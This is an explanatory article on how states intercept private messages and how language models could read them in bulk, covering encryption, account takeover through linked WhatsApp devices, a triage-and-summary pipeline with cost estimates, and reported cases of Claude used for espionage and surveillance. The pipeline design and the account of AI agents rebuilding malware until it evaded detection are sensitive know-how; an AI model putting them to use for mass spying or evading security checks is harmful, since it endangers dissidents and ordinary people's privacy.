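# State Surveillance of Private Messages with Language Models

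## How states monitored private messages before language models

In state surveillance of private messages, police or intelligence agencies collect and examine emails, texts, chats, letters and phone calls that people meant only for one another. For most of its history this was slow work, because someone had to open the envelopes or listen to the calls. Computers and cheap storage sped up collection much more than reading, and by the 2010s the largest agencies were copying far more than their staff could examine. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that reading. How much this changes surveillance depends on what agencies could already do without them.

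### Content, metadata and two ways of intercepting

A message's *content* is what it says, and its *metadata* is the record of who sent it, to whom, when and from where. A phone bill, for example, contains metadata about calls but not what was said in them.

Targeted interception starts from a suspect. According to the UK parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), a British agency asked a minister for a warrant that named a person or a set of premises and listed the suspect's *selectors*, meaning identifiers such as a phone number or an email address. The phone or internet company then picked out the traffic belonging to those identifiers and passed it to the agency almost live.

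In bulk interception, an agency taps a communications cable without first naming a target. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, chose which links to tap, then which of the passing messages to collect, then which of the collected messages to examine. At least one end of the communication had to be abroad, and the warrants that ministers issue under *Part 6 Bulk warrants* of the current statute still mainly cover overseas-related communications. Bulk warrants reach further than targeted ones. At the end of 2013, British agencies and police forces had 1,649 targeted warrants in force, nearly all for a single individual. A year later, 19 warrants covered all of GCHQ's bulk interception.

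(Even so, "bulk" did not mean "everything". Of roughly 100,000 channels that make up the core of the internet, GCHQ tapped a small percentage at any one time. The committee blacked out the exact figure.)

In *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered targeted and bulk interception different enough to need different legal tests. It thought bulk interception intrudes more on privacy with each stage. The intrusion is smallest when a computer copies and discards a message, and greatest when an analyst opens one.

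The committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ got most of the value of bulk interception from information about messages, including some details that computers extracted from the content, rather than from reading what people wrote. Metadata, unlike prose, comes in fields that a computer can easily sort and count. Content may therefore have been less valuable to the agency, or it may only have taken too much work to read. If the second explanation is right, content would become more useful relative to metadata as reading it took less work.

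### Selectors and keyword filters

Matching selectors is one of the simplest ways for a computer to filter messages. GCHQ's system compared the traffic on each tapped link with a list of identifiers, or selectors, kept whatever matched and discarded the rest. This works well for people the agency already knows about, but the only others it finds are those in touch with them.

To find people it doesn't already know about, an agency has to search for something other than a name or number. GCHQ did this with a second system, which ran on a smaller set of links and combined three or four criteria at a time to reduce accidental matches. Analysts saw the results as a list, like web search results, and chose which items to open. The cruder and more common tool is the keyword filter, which passes on any message containing a word from a set list.

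Germany published unusually frank numbers on how this performed. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched international traffic for approved terms in three subject areas. The Bundestag's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes* (2012), an annual account by the parliament's intelligence oversight panel, gives these totals for 2010:

| Subject | Search terms (second half of year) | Communications matched | Relevant | Roughly one in |
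|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1,808 | 10,213,329 | 29 | 350,000 |
| Arms and proliferation | 13,304 | 27,079,533 | 180 | 150,000 |
| People smuggling | 321 | 45,655 | 4 | 11,400 |

The panel blamed spam, which by common estimates made up about 90 percent of international email. The BND's search terms could include everyday words and words then in the news, which spammers also use, so the typical false match was an advertisement containing a topical word. Emails made up more than 99.9 percent of the terrorism matches, but the panel listed none of the 29 relevant items as an email. Seventeen came from web forums, seven were metadata records and five were voice calls. In 2009 the terrorism terms had matched 1.8 million communications, of which 69 were relevant. A year later they matched more than five times as many, but the number of relevant ones fell to 29.

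These figures are counts of matches, and software could presumably filter out much of the spam before an officer saw it. They also exclude relevant messages that were missed because they contained none of the words on the list.

Keyword filters miss messages that avoid the listed words. According to CNN's *NSA Translated Relevant Messages on 9/12* (2002), the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, picked up a person presumed to belong to al-Qaeda saying, "The match begins tomorrow," on 10 September 2001. A filter for *bomb*, *attack* and *hijack* would have missed this sentence, and adding *match* to the list would have flagged ordinary messages about football. Anyone who suspects a filter can avoid the words it is likely to contain, and people who plan crimes often do.

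A filter isn't what went wrong in this case, though. The NSA had the recording. Its translators got to it on 12 September.

### Someone still had to listen

The NSA was then receiving about two million communications an hour, CNN reported, and its director, Michael Hayden, told legislators that the agency could not translate all the potentially relevant ones on the day they came in. Intelligence officials added that a prompt translation would have given them nothing specific to act on. The congressional Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) confirmed that the NSA did not translate some communications from 8 to 10 September until after the attacks. It also described backlogs across the intelligence agencies and a shortage of linguists, with readiness at only 30 percent in the languages that mattered most for terrorism.

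The United States tried to fix this by spending more. Between 2001 and 2004, the FBI's budget for language work rose from $21.5 million to nearly $70 million, and its number of linguists grew from 883 to 1,214. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the bureau had still not reviewed much of the audio from its counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases. It had collected 1,675,268 hours from late 2001 to the end of 2003 and left 499,611 of them, or 30 percent, unreviewed. For the main counterterrorism languages, the share was 20 percent. These figures are rough because field offices compiled them by hand, but the bureau agreed that it could not review everything.

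Hiring was slow for reasons that more funding would not fix. The FBI took on one contract linguist for every 13 to 19 applicants it processed, and clearing a successful applicant took about 13 months. The auditors stressed that knowing the right language was not enough, because linguists also had to recognise coded words and catch what speakers only hinted at. The problem persisted for years. Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* summarises a follow-up audit, which found that a quarter of the audio from terrorism and counterintelligence investigations between 2003 and 2008 had not been reviewed.

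These recordings came from the bureau's own investigations, which one would expect to receive the most attention per hour of tape. GCHQ had the same problem. Its analysts never looked at the vast majority of the items that its selectors had picked out, although every item related to a known target. The Intelligence and Security Committee attributed this to a lack of resources.

Bulk collection greatly widened the gap between what states could record and what their analysts could listen to. In 2014 PBS relayed a Washington Post story about an NSA system named MYSTIC, which could record every phone call in a country and keep the recordings for a month. Analysts listened to "a fraction of 1 percent" of them.

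Computers had also begun to do some of the listening. Common Dreams (2015), drawing on reporting by Dan Froomkin of The Intercept, described NSA documents from 2006 about a tool that staff called "Google for Voice". It turned speech into rough transcripts and phonetic spellings that analysts could search, and other programs flagged conversations of interest. The Intercept (2015) reported that the NSA made widespread use of speech recognition. In Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, the civil-liberties lawyer Jennifer Granick argues that this had already transformed the economics of surveillance, since an agency could in principle transcribe every American phone call and search the text.

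Granick had a point, and it suggests that surveillance was already changing before chatbots arrived. But searching transcripts for words has the same faults as keyword filtering, and transcription errors add to them. Software could find the calls that contained the word *match*, but a person still had to work out what the speaker meant by it.

### Schneier's argument

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, published in December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes spying from surveillance. A private detective hired to spy on someone would bug their house or tap their phone and report what they said. One hired for surveillance would report where the person went, whom they met and what they bought. (The everyday sense of "surveillance" covers both.) The internet made surveillance cheap and universal because phones, bank cards and apps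 routinely record what people do. Spying stayed expensive because somebody had to make sense of the conversations. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit, because it can summarise an hour of talk in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows.

In this argument, the biggest change besides speed is that an agency can search stored messages later for answers about people it had no interest in when it collected them. Schneier's examples include finding everyone who discussed a given topic in the past month, checking whether somebody told a particular person to act as they did, and listing everyone who plans to attend a political protest. On this view, an agency could still search an unread backlog like the FBI's, provided that somebody kept the recordings.

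*AI and Spying*, Schneier's 2025 law-journal version, repeats the case almost unchanged. Schneier argues from what the tools can do and grants that they miss things and make mistakes, but gives no error rate or estimate of the cost of machine reading. The British and American records support Schneier's central claim that the need for human labour was what limited the reading of content.

### What a language model is

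A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers in small steps to improve the predictions. To predict well across that much writing, the program has to learn grammar, facts, figures of speech and how one sentence bears on another, in many languages. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it normally responds to a request by attempting to carry it out.

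With a language model, anyone monitoring messages can use an instruction instead of a word list. An officer can describe in a sentence what to look for ("messages in which someone seems to be arranging a protest"), and the model will sort messages by that description with few or no examples. It can also translate messages in foreign languages and summarize a month of chat in a paragraph. Searching by meaning works differently. A model converts each message into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the computer then looks for the lists closest to that of the query. A search for plans to demonstrate can thus find "see everyone in the square at six", which shares no word with it. A model might also flag "the match begins tomorrow" as odd in a conversation between two people who never mention sport, though they may really be discussing a match and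 simply not have mentioned it earlier.

### Warnings from 2021 to 2024

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, researchers included surveillance and censorship in a catalogue of the risks of language models. They illustrated the risk with a request to go through some text and flag anything critical of the government. They reasoned that a model needs only a few examples to become an accurate classifier, so the cost of finding dissenters could fall sharply. They classed this as an anticipated risk, meaning they had no case of it to report.

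Two years later Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, tried it. He asked ChatGPT how suspicious it is to say "I really hate the president", and it sensibly answered that disliking a politician is normal but that specific threats would be different. Stanley then asked it to rate a list of statements for suspiciousness from 1 to 10. It did so with some caveats, and gave high scores to some innocent remarks that involved fiction, sarcasm or exaggeration. One of the statements was a real tweet from 2012 by a British tourist who had used "destroy" as slang for partying, about an upcoming trip to Los Angeles. Human officials had already misread that tweet. They held the man for 12 hours and searched the luggage for shovels, because another tweet had joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe.

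A handful of statements put to one early chatbot can't establish an error rate, and Stanley called the experiment rudimentary, but the accompanying reasoning has held up better. A program that considers context will ignore many harmless uses of alarming words, but it may also link harmless words that no keyword list would contain, such as "fertilizer" and "truck", and infer a bomb. Stanley worried more that if institutions came to trust such a program, they would monitor far more conversations and flag more innocent people in total, even if it was more accurate than a keyword list.

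Anwar and colleagues noted in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) that automated censorship of text still relied mainly on matching keywords, and that people easily got around it. They expected language models to allow much more sophisticated monitoring at scale, and speech-to-text software to extend it to phone calls and video messages. They asked developers to prevent this misuse of their models. Investigators have since documented states using language models for such monitoring.

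## How a state obtains readable messages

A language model cannot classify or translate a properly encrypted message, which looks like a string of random characters. An agency must first obtain readable text, and the number of people it can monitor depends largely on where it gets that text.

### What end-to-end encryption protects

Much of the encryption on the internet protects a message only as far as the company that runs the service. An ordinary email may cross the network scrambled, but the mail provider unscrambles it, stores it and can read it. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message, because the company that carries it doesn't have the key. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage work this way.

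The two devices need to agree on a shared key over a network that others may be watching. In a toy version, Ana and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Ana picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, which is 17. Ben does the same with his secret number, 3, and sends back 10. Ana then raises 10 to the power of 7, Ben raises 17 to the power of 3, and each divides the result by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, but neither secret number.

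Anyone could find secrets this small by trying every possible number, so real systems use numbers too large for that. Most messaging apps use a more compact version of the same idea, which replaces the powers with points on an *elliptic curve*. The better apps also change keys constantly, so that one stolen key decrypts few messages.

All this hides the content from anyone tapping the cable and from the company itself. It doesn't hide the metadata, because the service has to know where to deliver each message. How much of that it keeps varies. When a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal's developers in 2016, they could supply only the date on which the user had created the account and the date of its last connection, but other services log far more. The text is also exposed on the phones at both ends, where people have to be able to read it, and any participant can copy it or pass it on. (On-device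 scanning, the subject of a European dispute covered in a later section, would check messages at this point.)

### Calls, texts and email in transit

Ordinary phone calls and SMS texts are not end-to-end encrypted. A phone usually encrypts its radio signal to the nearest mast, but the phone company then handles the content in readable form. Many countries require phone companies to install equipment for passing calls and texts to the authorities, and whoever controls that equipment could intercept those of any customer.

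Since there is no technical barrier, the law is the main thing stopping a government from doing this at home, but it doesn't stop foreign governments. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several American phone companies and copied, among other things, information that police had requested under court orders. Officials then advised people to switch to end-to-end encrypted apps.

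When the BND ran its search terms over international traffic in 2010, most email crossed the cables unencrypted. Mail companies now encrypt most of it between their servers, so a cable tap yields fewer readable messages than it did then, but the companies still hold readable copies.

### Orders to companies, cloud backups and stolen mailboxes

Police and intelligence agencies can order a provider to hand over whatever it holds in readable form from an account, which may include years of email, direct messages and photos. An order usually names particular accounts, but Google and Meta each receive hundreds of thousands of government requests a year. Courts and company lawyers can narrow or refuse a request, and a company in another country may ignore it. End-to-end encryption is a stronger protection because the company has no readable text to hand over.

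Backups often give a state a way around end-to-end encryption. Many people back up their phones to a cloud service, and by default Apple holds the keys to iCloud backups, which can include iMessage conversations. A state can therefore order Apple to hand over messages that nobody could have read in transit. Apple and WhatsApp both offer end-to-end encrypted backups, but these protect a conversation only if everyone in it turns them on. In February 2025 Apple withdrew this option from British users after the UK government had reportedly ordered it, in secret, to provide access.

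A state that can't order a provider to hand over messages may steal them instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a suspected Russian espionage group that took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. The group did this mostly by tricking people into approving a sign-in. Anthropic's evidence fits earlier public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

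### Seized phones and spyware

Investigators with an unlocked phone can read nearly everything its owner can, across all the apps, and sometimes messages the owner deleted. Police forces buy tools that get past the lock screen on many models. This method requires physical possession of each phone, but the number of searches can still be large. US Customs and Border Protection counted about 47,000 searches of travellers' devices in the 2024 fiscal year, most of them quick manual checks. Each phone also exposes everyone who has written to its owner. A long passcode and up-to-date software make extraction harder, and disappearing messages leave less to find.

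Spyware lets a state read the messages on a phone remotely and continuously. The operator exploits a flaw in the phone's software, or tricks the owner into installing the spyware, and then reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. These flaws are expensive, and each use risks discovery, which leads the phone's maker to fix the flaw. Governments have therefore mostly aimed spyware at selected people. In 2019, WhatsApp found that customers of the Israeli company NSO had targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users.

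A state could widen that reach by taking control of a whole service or by automating work on its malware. In 2020 French police put malware on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals, and investigators obtained the messages of about 60,000 users. The group in Anthropic's report automated the upkeep of its malware for Windows, Android and iPhones. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect it and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected again. Anthropic concludes that this shifts the burden back onto defenders. That seems right for rewriting malware, but it applies less to finding a new flaw in a current iPhone.

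### Linking another device

WhatsApp lets people read their chats on a computer by linking it to their account as a "companion device". The Russian group took over accounts by linking its own browser to them in this way. The victims' contacts then unknowingly encrypted their messages for that browser as well, so the group could read them without breaking the encryption.

The group set up the linked browsers so that victims would not notice anyone reading, and exported Russian and Ukrainian conversations in bulk. It targeted at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials, though Anthropic's word "targeted" leaves open what the group got from them. Across the operation, the group used a language model to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

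A linked device can show new messages as they arrive and often some of the older ones. The agency still has to gain access to each account separately, so it can read the messages of the people it targets and of whoever writes to them, though software can run many attempts in parallel. People can defend against this by checking the list of linked devices in the app and removing any they don't recognise, but few will think to look.

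### Joining the conversation

An agency can also become one of the participants. An officer or informant who joins a group chat sees every message from then on, sometimes the earlier ones, and often the other members' phone numbers. WhatsApp groups can hold about a thousand people and Telegram groups 200,000, so one account can cover a great many. Organisers can vet newcomers, which works in a group of twelve friends and hardly at all in a public channel that wants to recruit. (Monitored Uyghur chat groups come up in the section on known systems.)

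The FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called Anom, which sent investigators a copy of every message. By 2021, it had spread to about 12,000 devices and yielded 27 million messages.

Apart from the phone networks and the big providers, nearly all these routes require an agency to choose a person, a phone or a group beforehand. With end-to-end encryption, an agency can therefore still read many individuals' messages, but it loses the bulk collection of readable messages needed for the mass searches that Schneier described.

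### AI assistants as a new store of private text

AI assistants are building up a new collection of readable messages. The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, an opinion article from August 2026, discusses a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search the user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats and send replies. The user has to grant access, but the other people in those conversations can't refuse it or find out about it. According to the article, OpenAI says that the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for it, builds no standing index and by default stores conversations on the Mac.

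Those limits matter because a company can't be ordered to produce an archive it never made. But unless the model runs on the Mac, the passages it works on must be sent to the company's servers, where what happens to them depends on the company's policy rather than on encryption. People have long been able to forward a screenshot of a conversation, but an assistant with access to years of messages can retrieve far more, including messages from people who have never used a chatbot.

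People also write to chatbots about illnesses, marriages, legal trouble and politics, often at more length than they would to a friend. The company usually keeps these conversations in a form it can read, and deleting one may not erase the company's copy. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, attacked this arrangement in a podcast published in November 2026. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected above all to how AI companies look for misuse. Their software scores everything users do for "badness" and passes the worst to human reviewers. He said that a chat that feels like talking with a friend is really "a huge group chat". He thinks the result is larger and more efficient than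 any earlier surveillance system.

He runs a rival service, so he has a commercial interest in making this claim, and a company's search for hackers differs from a state's search for dissidents. But a government can demand the conversations, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities, where appropriate, about the cases in its report.

That same report is the best argument for monitoring. Anthropic could describe the WhatsApp takeovers and cut the group off from Claude because it could see what the group was doing with the model. A company that couldn't read anything would probably have kept helping Russian spies without knowing it. Other methods can also catch such people, and Microsoft had already described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026. Monitoring also fails against anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, so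 the most careful spies can avoid monitoring more easily than ordinary users can.

Marlinspike would rather monitor the models than the people. Companies would train small models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and use them to check the general models. This might catch a model that tends to deceive or to help with break-ins. It is less clear how it would deal with a person who splits a harmful job into harmless-looking requests, because the evidence is in the user's side of the conversation.

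Marlinspike's chatbot, Confer, keeps the text from the provider. A chatbot can't do this quite as WhatsApp does, because the model has to read a message to answer it. One solution is to run the model on the user's device, which limits its size. Confer and Apple's Private Cloud Compute instead run it in a sealed-off part of a server, whose memory the operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. The user's device checks which software is running there before it sends anything. Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken into several such designs. If a provider really can't read the conversations, it has little to hand over, but it also can't spot a spy among its customers.

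### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Everything so far assumes that the encryption is secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods used online, in the course of testing models they had not released. They saw no immediate danger to the public, and said the flaws did not extend to the newer US *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also said they had told the US government and were withholding their methods.

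For messages that a state has already copied in encrypted form, the important question is which algorithms are weak, and by how much. Neither the companies nor the government has said. As Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out, they haven't even said whether the flaws merely weaken the affected standards or break them completely. (Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on post-quantum algorithms that week. It is unrelated, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, explains that using it would take a quantum computer bigger than the universe.)

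In an advisory of 2 December, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to move quickly to the post-quantum standards and listed older algorithms to look for. Outsiders have studied the advisory for signs that some of those algorithms can be broken. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but left out a larger curve and RSA, an older method. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, also inferred a break in elliptic-curve systems. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curve and RSA, so the same preference would be expected in the new advisory with or without an attack.

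If Valsorda is right, the attack matters for private messages because one of those 256-bit curves was long the default in Signal and WhatsApp (Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). In the toy example, the attack would be a shortcut from the 17 that Ana sent to the 7 that she kept secret. An agency that had recorded the exchange could then work out the key years later.

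How much an agency could read would depend on the cost of breaking each key. If a key cost a few cents, the agency could decrypt stored traffic in bulk and give it to a language model, and encryption would no longer limit surveillance to people the agency had singled out. If each key took weeks on a supercomputer, the agency could open only a few chosen conversations, and it would have to repeat the work for apps that keep changing keys. The official assurance that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" is equally consistent with this second case and with there being no practical attack.

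Some newer messages are safer. Signal added a post-quantum method to its key agreement in 2023, and iMessage has also had such protection for years, according to AppleInsider's *Where and how Apple has already implemented post quantum encryption* (2026). Signal combines the old method with the new one, so an attacker has to break both. Messages sent before such upgrades have only the old protection. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) sensibly advise ordinary users to keep their software up to date, but updates don't protect messages that someone has already copied.

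The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. Bellovin observes that the agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, and that most people don't. A purchase history will be worthless by then, but a list of who helped organise a protest in 2022 could still get people arrested if a state decrypted it in 2030.

The announcement does not show that any state can read stored WhatsApp or Signal messages today, and outsiders have little way to check. The NSA, which is also responsible for protecting American communications, knows more about the weaknesses than it has published. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a post updated on 7 December, says the government had still not named the affected algorithms. It also cites a Reuters report from the day before that the NSA had already made the AI companies stop their cryptography research and had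 proposed rules for resuming it.

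## Reading messages in bulk: the steps and the cost

An agency that holds millions of readable messages still has to find the few that an officer should see. Agencies don't publish the designs of the systems they use for this, though officials give some hints. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI will do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". In a request for NSA records, the ACLU (2024) listed processing intercepted calls and texts among the agency's possible uses of AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study published in November 2026, had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and speeches.

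The parts are ordinary commercial software. Schneier cites a car company that sends its passengers' conversations to Google's Gemini model, which sorts them by content and raises an alert when one looks risky. An engineer building a similar system for an agency would probably take the steps in roughly the following order.

### From recordings to conversations

Speech is transcribed first, because the later steps work on text. Modern speech-recognition programs work much like language models, predicting each word from the sound and the words before it. This is how they choose between "write" and "right". When the connection is poor, the same method sometimes produces a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

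Transcription is now cheap. OpenAI's price list charges $0.0045 a minute for its standard service, or 27 cents an hour. At that price, the half-million hours of audio that the FBI had left unreviewed at the end of 2003 would cost about $135,000 to transcribe. The bureau was then spending nearly $70 million a year on language work. (The comparison flatters the machine, because wiretaps are often noisy and a transcript doesn't explain what speakers only hint at.)

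Next, software uses metadata to group the messages into conversations, based on who wrote to whom, in which chat and how close together in time. A message such as "Yes, six, and bring the other one" can't be understood alone, but the ten messages before it may make its meaning clear.

Another small program, which can run on an ordinary processor, identifies the language, usually from typical sequences of letters. It works badly on very short messages, on people who switch languages in mid-sentence, and on Arabic or Hindi typed in Latin letters. Language models do best in languages with a lot of text online. They split words of less common languages into more tokens, which raises the price of processing them. A message in Burmese can take several times as many tokens as the same message in English.

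### Triage and closer reading

The agency could now give every conversation to its best model, but that would be expensive. Starting with *triage*, a quick first sorting by a small model, is cheaper. A small model has fewer internal numbers than a large one, so it does less arithmetic for each token, but it is worse at irony, hints and long chains of reasoning.

The small model gets an instruction, a message and a little of the surrounding conversation. The instruction might be to score from 0 to 10 how likely the writer is to be arranging to buy a weapon. The model returns only the score, and the agency sets the cut-off for sending a conversation to the next stage. A lower cut-off catches more of the messages the agency wants but sends on many more conversations, so the agency's choice is likely to depend partly on how many it can afford to read at that stage.

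A larger model then reads the conversations that pass. It can translate and summarise them, and pull out names, places, dates and plans. The system stores the results as a record with a link to the original messages. An officer can search these records, for instance to list every meeting planned in one town next week, which would be impractical with the raw chats.

The summary contains what the model's instructions asked for and anything else the model happened to include. If the instructions were about weapons, a remark about a labor strike may be missing from every summary, even though it is still in the messages.

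### Searching by meaning

For that reason an agency would probably also index the messages themselves. A keyword index lists the messages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. An index for search by meaning stores an *embedding* of each message, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from the text.

Developers train such a model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. Training adjusts the model until the two texts in a pair get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a person could name. A toy version with three numbers is enough to show the comparison:

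| Text | List of numbers | Closeness to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "plans for a street protest" | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.00 |
| "bring the banners, we start from the bridge" | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.96 |
| "my skin protests whenever I wear wool" | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 |

To measure how close the two lists are, the computer multiplies their first numbers together, then their second, then their third, and adds the results. For the message about banners, this gives 0.48 + 0.48 + 0, or 0.96. A keyword search for "protest" that also accepted other endings would return the message about wool and miss the one about banners. Search by meaning ranks the message about banners above the one about wool. It can also match an English query to a Persian message, because the training pairs included translations.

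Computing these lists takes little computation, but storing them takes space. An index entry of 1,000 one-byte numbers takes up about eight times as much space as the short text message it represents. Comparing a query with billions of lists one by one would be slow, so the software groups similar lists beforehand and searches only the groups nearest the query, which means it misses a few good matches.

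Keyword search remains better for finding exact details such as phone numbers, surnames and flight numbers. Search by meaning blurs these details because it uses a list of numbers to represent the general sense of a message. It also handles negation poorly, since "I'm going to the march" and "I'm not going to the march" get very similar lists. It always returns the nearest messages, even when none is relevant. And it does little to uncover code words, so it would group "the match begins tomorrow" with messages about football even if "match" meant something else. Practical systems therefore usually combine the two kinds of search and use a model that reads the whole conversation to detect code words.

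The last step lets an official ask questions in plain language. Suppose someone types, "Who first suggested the strike at the port, and who passed it on?" A model turns the question into several searches, by keyword, by meaning and by date. The system fetches the best few dozen passages, and the model reads them and writes an answer with links to the messages. The official might ask in December about messages from March. (Rules about who may search stored messages, and for what, mostly date from the time of keywords and selectors, which causes difficulties for a later section on legal limits.)

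The answer can only be as good as the passages the search found. If the first person to make a suggestion worded it unusually, the search may miss it, and the model may confidently name the second person instead.

### What the reading costs

Companies that run language models charge by the token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the price list of a Chinese developer, gives the basic rule: multiply the number of tokens by the price. A system with several stages adds them up:

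cost per day = (tokens read in stage 1 × price 1) + (tokens read in stage 2 × price 2) + …

If people in a country send 500 million messages a day, that is equivalent to 20 from each of the roughly 25 million SIM cards that one system in Mali monitored. At 30 tokens per message, or about twenty English words, the messages total 15 billion tokens. The small model also has to read instructions and some neighbouring messages. If these bring the total to five times as much, it reads 75 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, triage costs $7,500 a day.

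Suppose the system passes on the conversation for one message in a hundred. The larger model then reads 5 million conversations a day. At 2,000 tokens each, that is another 10 billion tokens, which cost $20,000 at $2 per million. Two thousand tokens is about 65 messages, so much of each conversation would come from earlier days. The two stages together cost $27,500 a day, or about $10 million a year.

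At five seconds per message, human readers would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 694,000 hours, to read one day's traffic. That would take about 87,000 people reading eight hours a day without breaks or days off, or more than 120,000 if they had weekends off. East Germany's Stasi, one of the largest secret police forces in history for the size of its country, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and most of them did other work.

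The assumed prices are those OpenAI charges for input, which are $0.10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, and $2 for the mid-sized GPT-6 Sol. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as suited to routine extraction and summarising, which is most of what triage requires. The estimate so far covers only input tokens. OpenAI also charges for output tokens, at five times the input price for both models. If Luna writes 5 tokens for each message and Sol writes a 200-token summary of each conversation, the bill rises to $38,750 a day, or $14 million a year.

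The same calculation, with the writing included, gives very different totals at other published prices:

| Prices used | Triage, per day | Closer reading, per day | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, June 2026 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $62 million |
| GPT-6 Luna and Sol, late September 2026 | $8,750 | $30,000 | $14 million |
| The same two, at half price for work that can wait | $4,375 | $15,000 | $7 million |
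| DeepSeek V4 Flash for both stages, in 24-hour batches | $3,975 | $590 | $1.7 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September, for both stages | $875,000 | $150,000 | $374 million |

The June prices come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, a data scientist's timeline of the companies' price war. The yearly bill fell by more than three quarters in three months, and Woolf, who uses these models for programming, saw no sign that the companies had lowered quality to cut prices. The half-price rate is OpenAI's rate for batch processing, as listed in CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. Companies give this discount to customers who can wait for results, as an agency sorting yesterday's messages often can.

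DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, so any company can run it and compete on price. The table uses the batch rates of one such company, Doubleword, which charges $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.09 per million written. DeepSeek has replaced V4 Flash with a newer version, but an agency can keep running the old one for as long as it likes. V4 Flash would read messages less carefully in the second stage than a stronger model would, and whether this matters depends on what the agency is looking for.

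The reason for triage is that reading everything with the flagship model, as in the last row, would cost 26 times as much as using Luna and Sol. The cost also depends heavily on the share of messages that pass triage. If the small model passed five in a hundred instead of one, closer reading with Sol would cost $150,000 a day and the year's total would approach $58 million.

Prices can also rise. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) listed Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, at $2 per million input tokens until the end of November and $4 from 1 December. But even at ten times the September prices, the Luna and Sol system would cost around $140 million a year, which a medium-sized intelligence service could afford.

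### What the sum leaves out

Including phone calls would raise the cost most. An hour of talk comes to about 12,000 tokens, which Luna can read once for a tenth of a cent, but transcribing the hour first costs 27 cents. If a country's people spoke on the phone for 100 million minutes a day, transcription alone would cost $164 million a year at OpenAI's price. An agency would presumably pay less by running free speech-recognition software on its own machines, but speech would still cost far more than text.

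The agency has to collect the messages before a model can read them, and for encrypted services that can be the hardest and most expensive step. It also has to store the messages, maintain the index, and protect a collection that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

Engineers used to be a large cost too. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a single consultant who used Claude "as the engineering workforce" for a surveillance platform. Anthropic disclosed the case in September 2026 and linked the consultant to Mali's intelligence service. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concluded that the barriers to such spying are falling. Because the case involved one consultant with a subscription, it is good evidence about the cost of starting a national system, but weak evidence about the cost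 of running one for years.

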